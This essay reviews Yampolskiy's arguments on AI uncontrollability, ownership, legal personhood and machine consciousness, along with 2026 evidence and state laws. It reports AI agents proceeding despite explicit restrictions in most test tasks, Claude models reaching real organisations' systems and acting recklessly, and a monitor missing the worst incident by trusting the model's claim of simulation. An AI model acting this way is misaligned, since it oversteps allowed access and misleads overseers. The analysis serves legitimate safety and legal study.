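Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, tries to give the fourth premise a mathematical basis. Engineers often require accidents that could kill more people to be rarer. The rule is F × N^α ≤ k, where F is the yearly frequency of an accident, N is the number of deaths, α is at least 1 and k is a constant. Yao argues that more capable systems could do more damage, so the acceptable error shrinks towards zero as capability grows without limit.

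However, the number of people who can die is limited. Suppose that α is 1 and society accepts an accident that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years. By the same rule, it would accept one that kills all eight billion once in 80 billion years. Nobody knows how to show that an AI system meets such a strict standard, but the
 acceptable risk is not zero. The world already fails this standard, since asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs probably arrive every hundred million years or so. People may reasonably set a stricter limit for risks they create themselves, but they would still prefer a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to one in ten.

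Yao also argues that checking a system remains intractable in the worst case even if some error is allowed. Like Rice's theorem, this applies to the hardest cases, which designers can try to avoid.

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that control is possible. Ideally, he would like a constructive proof, one that shows how to do it. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to build, and drug companies work under a similar one, although regulators ask them for evidence from trials rather than certainty. But the rule cannot settle whether control is possible, because the lack of a proof does not show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is.

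The alternative is to treat controllability as a matter of degree. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define it as people's ability to reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict an AI system while it is running, without spoiling its ordinary usefulness. They gave AI agents 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction. The agents proceeded despite the restriction in 63% of the tasks, and two kinds of added safeguard reduced this only to 58% and 59%. These rates are poor, though they don't describe everyday use because the tasks were deliberately difficult. Better engineering could improve them, and developers could set a required level of control before releasing a system.

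### Will every safety mechanism fail?

Yampolskiy makes one prediction that people can compare with events. He writes that if he is right, every future safety mechanism will fall short and eventually fail in some way. Failures can support this prediction, but no finite period of success can count against it, because he also advises anyone whose security system hasn't failed to "just wait longer".

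Recent evidence supports the argument to some extent. In May, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, judged that the AI company Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In its next risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of a different risk, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

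In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four actual failures in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors would have missed the worst incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

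A proof that superintelligence cannot be controlled would have to cover every method that anyone might invent, and neither METR's review nor Anthropic's assessment does that. METR found that one company had not made a strong enough case about one risk, which doesn't show that nobody could make one. The incidents involved particular models and a particular mistake, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. Other monitors caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them, and newer models did less harm in a simulated replication, though still at rates Anthropic found concerning.

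### What Yampolskiy recommends

Yampolskiy first asks that people be able to undo any decision they make about AI, including a decision to put one in charge. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's expectation that programmers will at some point make a last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. But an undo button would itself be a safety mechanism, and Yampolskiy predicts that safety mechanisms eventually fail. It would be most useful before an AI became powerful enough to interfere with it.

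He also suggests building many powerful but narrow systems instead of one general agent, an approach called Comprehensive AI Services. One system might design drugs and another plan deliveries, with people doing the general thinking in between. Each would be easier to control because it has fewer ways to go wrong. Yampolskiy notes that the combined systems might act as an AGI, so somebody would also have to control how they work together.

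He also proposes establishing clear boundaries between controllable and uncontrollable AI. His argument covers only the worst case and a few easy ones, such as the tic-tac-toe program, so it gives little indication of where most systems would fall. Such boundaries would make his next proposal, for limited moratoria and partial bans, much easier to apply, because lawmakers would know which systems to ban.

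Finally, Yampolskiy wants more people and more money for safety research. Some of that work should examine the safety mechanisms themselves, because they can introduce new weaknesses. A feature that lets developers correct an AI, for instance, could also let an attacker take it over. He says his results are no excuse to give up, just as Gödel's theorems did not stop mathematicians from working, and that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts". This is a good reason to fund the research if partial safety is worth having.

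## Ownership, legal personhood and consciousness

Yampolskiy argues in *Unownability of AI*, which appears to be the source of chapter 5, that nobody can own an advanced AI if nobody can control it. His practical concern is that somebody has to answer for the harm an AI does. He quotes computer scientists who think that people must prove a model belongs to a company before they can hold the company accountable for it.

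### Owning what nobody controls

The core of the argument has three premises:

1. To own something intangible, a person must control it.
2. To control an AI, a person must understand how it makes decisions and be able to predict them.
3. Nobody can fully do either for an AI at or above human level.

If existing models already count as AGI, as Yampolskiy has suggested, his argument about ownership implies that OpenAI does not own the models it charges people to use.

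The word "control" changes meaning between the first premise and the second. Yampolskiy takes the legal requirement from a handbook on intangibles. Under international accounting rules, a company controls an intangible asset if it can collect the benefits and keep other people from getting them. Lawyers likewise tend to treat ownership as a set of rights against other people, such as the rights to use a thing, exclude others from it and sell it. An owner can have all of these without knowing what the thing will do next.

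A person can own a dog without knowing why it hates the postman or when it will bite him. A thief would have to give the dog back, and its owner may have to pay for the bite. Lawyers already take the comparison with AI seriously. Mayrhofer's *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* compares liability for the acts of people, animals and machines.

Wild animals suit Yampolskiy's argument better. Under common law, someone who catches a fox owns it, but generally loses ownership if it escapes and returns to the wild. A superintelligence that copied itself onto other people's computers and ignored its developer would be more like the fox than a dog. Even then, the developer might remain responsible. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the last keeper of an escaped animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it on.

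Companies are another difficult case for Yampolskiy's view of ownership. A person with ten shares in a large company can neither predict nor control it, but she and the other shareholders own it in the ordinary sense. The company is also a legal person, meaning that it has rights and duties in law. Yampolskiy suggests that AI personhood would make ownership harder and that owning an AI with a right to freedom would be slavery. The point about slavery is reasonable, but companies show that a legal person need not have a right to freedom.

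*Unownability of AI* leaves each jurisdiction to interpret its own ownership laws, and lawyers have started to suggest rules. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers giving an autonomous AI to its creator, if the creator can be traced. If not, and the AI sits on a server that only one person or company uses, it could go with the server. Otherwise it could belong to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody, with a bounty for capturing an AI that does more harm than good. These rules might work well for a stray program, but they would not help much with a superintelligence that nobody could capture, where the dispute does come down to uncontrollability.

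### Weights, output and acts

Yampolskiy's more practical points concern a model's weights, and they apply even to systems that people control. A thief can sometimes copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The developer could add a watermark by training the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, but attackers have found ways to remove watermarks. Training records could also help prove ownership, although a thief who trained the model further would have records too. If a stolen AI kept rewriting itself, its owner might eventually be unable to describe what was stolen.

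All of this makes ownership hard to prove but does not make it impossible. A stolen bicycle still belongs to its owner after the thief repaints it. Yampolskiy asks for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", but that is the standard for criminal convictions. Civil courts, which hear most property disputes, usually decide by whose claim is more likely to be true.

Ownership of a model's output is a separate question. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI may own what it invents, citing a South African patent that names an AI as the inventor. But the patent belongs to Stephen Thaler, who built the AI. Pearlman (2018), in *Recognizing Artificial Intelligence AI as Authors and Inventors*, proposed a similar arrangement for the United States, in which the AI would be the author or inventor and people would hold the rights. *Artificial Creations* (2020) reaches a similar result by tying ownership to investment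 and legal capacity, which an AI lacks.

People can also be held responsible for what an AI does without owning it. Employers pay for damage their staff cause at work, even though they don't own their staff. A legislature could make developers or users liable in the same way, which would address Yampolskiy's worry about responsibility even if he were right about ownership.

### A company with nobody in it

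An AI could get legal rights without any change in the law, according to Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*. He takes the method from the law professor Shawn Bayern:

1. A person sets up a limited liability company in a US state, with herself as its only member (roughly, its owner).
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI decides.
3. She leaves, and the company carries on without any members.

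Bayern (2019) explains in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the AI could then make contracts, own property, and sue or be sued through the company. He calls this legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it." Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without a member, so the agreement would have to override that rule.

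In Bayern's scheme, the company is the legal person and the AI is its property. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, describes the scheme as a company without members that owns the AI. On that description, the scheme needs an AI that somebody can own, which doesn't fit well with chapter 5.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) answers colleagues who expect that courts would find some way to stop this, perhaps from fear of robots or because law exists to serve humans. He thinks one willing state would be enough, since the others would almost certainly recognise its companies. However, a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2016) notes that it is unclear how far foreign countries would tolerate such novel uses of another country's type of company. The post also describes a more ordinary way this could happen, in which directors come to rely so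 heavily on an AI that it runs the company in practice. This would not require anyone to plan it, and it seems more likely than Bayern's scheme.

Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, favors giving autonomous systems a status between object and person, which he calls partial legal capacity.

### What Yampolskiy fears

Yampolskiy points out that Bayern's method sets no minimum level of intelligence. A program made of a few "if" statements could run a company and so gain rights that some people lack. He considers this an indignity and gives the example of Sophia, a robot that received Saudi citizenship when Saudi women were not yet allowed to drive. But denying Sophia citizenship would not have helped the women, and the wrong lay in how the country treated them.

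He also worries that anybody could put an ideology, which he calls a "selfish meme", in charge of a company. Such a company might flood the courts with lawsuits, search the law for loopholes, or set up a second company to commit a crime and then dissolve. He quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who notes that an algorithm in charge of a company cannot go to prison and has no friends or relatives to shame it. It could copy itself into a new company within an hour for about $70. These are Yampolskiy's best points on personhood, and none requires superintelligence. People already hide behind shell companies, and an AI could make this cheaper and leave no human to prosecute.

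His arguments about wealth and votes are weaker. He calculates that a million dollars invested for 150 years at past rates of return would grow to $1.6 trillion. This ignores inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, the money would buy what about $19 billion buys today. A charitable foundation could also build up this much money without any AI. He also writes that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allows companies to make unrestricted donations to politicians. The decision allows unlimited independent spending on campaigns, but direct corporate donations to federal candidates remain illegal.

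Yampolskiy expects AI companies to set a precedent for equal civil rights, after which AIs could outvote people by copying themselves. But companies have been legal persons for centuries and still cannot vote in national elections. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes a "bundle theory" in which personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties. If that is right, a legislature could let an AI hold a bank account without giving it a vote. The danger would be much greater if an AI could manipulate the legislature, but in that case people would already have lost control of it.

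### The law in 2026

Yampolskiy thought a law excluding AI from personhood might be desirable but was unlikely, because it would require changes to company law in many jurisdictions. Several American states have since taken a simpler approach. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise personhood for AI, as well as for weather and plants. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, a Tennessee act excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state code. The law firm Orrick dates the act to April 2026.

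The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed such laws, including North Dakota. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes its sponsor telling reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is challenging Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026.

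These laws may not stop Bayern's method, because companies remain legal persons. The Utah Code (2024) defines personhood to include the rights of a person "other than an individual", so a court might apply the ban to a company with an AI and no people in it. On a literal reading, though, the company holds the rights, not the AI. An Ohio bill, still pending in June, would more directly bar AI systems from leading a company, owning property or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

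Yampolskiy was therefore too pessimistic about whether legislators would act, but he may have been right that they would leave company law alone.

### The Pope's warning

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, delivered on 30 October 2026, Leo XIV told a meeting at the Vatican that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave anyone they harm to deal with a faceless entity.

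The European Parliament suggested "electronic personality" for robots in 2017 with nearly the opposite hope. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the idea was to give victims somebody to claim from when nobody could trace the harm to a particular human's fault. Later European and international documents have tended to warn against treating AI as human.

The outcome for victims depends largely on whether the AI company can pay them. A well-insured company might pay faster than a developer who spent years denying fault. If the company had no assets or insurance, victims could not collect on a judgment against it or recover the money from its founder. Founders would have an obvious reason to keep assets out of such companies, so the Pope's warning seems sound unless the law also requires insurance or keeps a human liable.

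### Testing a machine with illusions

Leo also told the meeting that AI systems have no experiences and do not know joy or pain. Yampolskiy (2017) disagrees in *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, where he proposes using optical illusions to detect qualia. Qualia are what experiences feel like from the inside, such as the redness of red.

Yampolskiy proposes testing whether a system has experiences by showing it an illusion it hasn't seen before and asking a multiple-choice question about what it sees. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. If the system gives the answer a person would give, Yampolskiy concludes that it probably experienced the illusion. Repeating the test makes luck an unlikely explanation, since a system guessing among four options would get ten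 questions right about once in a million attempts. Failing the test doesn't show that a system lacks experiences, because its experiences might be unlike ours.

Researchers had already found neural networks that respond to the Müller-Lyer illusion much as people do. Yampolskiy concluded that even the simple AIs of 2017 were "rudimentary conscious".

The obvious objection to the test is that a system could work out what people would see without seeing anything itself. Yampolskiy replies that if the system does this by running a model of a human mind, and that model generates experiences, then the whole system has them. But the test was meant to establish whether the model has experiences.

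A much simpler system could pass. A grey square looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, and a short program that compares each patch of an image with its surroundings would produce the same result. Yampolskiy himself quotes a review of models that reproduced human responses to illusions without any learning, some by imitating how cells in the visual system filter images. Passing therefore shows that a system processes images somewhat as people do. It is evidence of experience only for someone who already believes that such processing involves experience.

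Yampolskiy might accept that the short program is conscious. He ends by suggesting that qualia are a side effect of computing, like the heat from a processor. He notes that if every computation has this side effect, his theory becomes panpsychism, the view that experience is everywhere. But then a computer that failed the test would also be conscious, so the test would be unnecessary.

These questions do not depend on whether people can control AI, and even a perfectly obedient machine might suffer. Yampolskiy writes that it would be cruel to create sentient systems for menial jobs, and that a research ethics board would be unlikely to approve such an experiment.

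The case for AI welfare does not depend on his test either. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It also reports that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But developers can run enormous numbers of copies of a system, so a mistake about whether it suffers could be very large. The article therefore proposes that laws against AI personhood expire after a set period, perhaps ten years, unless legislators renew them. The laws would keep companies from shifting blame onto their software now, and the expiry date would force legislators to look at the evidence again.

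Protection from cruelty would not require legal personhood. A dog is property and cannot vote or sue, but its owner still commits a crime by torturing it. If the evidence that AI systems suffer became strong enough, a legislature could protect them in the same way without creating any of the rights that Yampolskiy fears.
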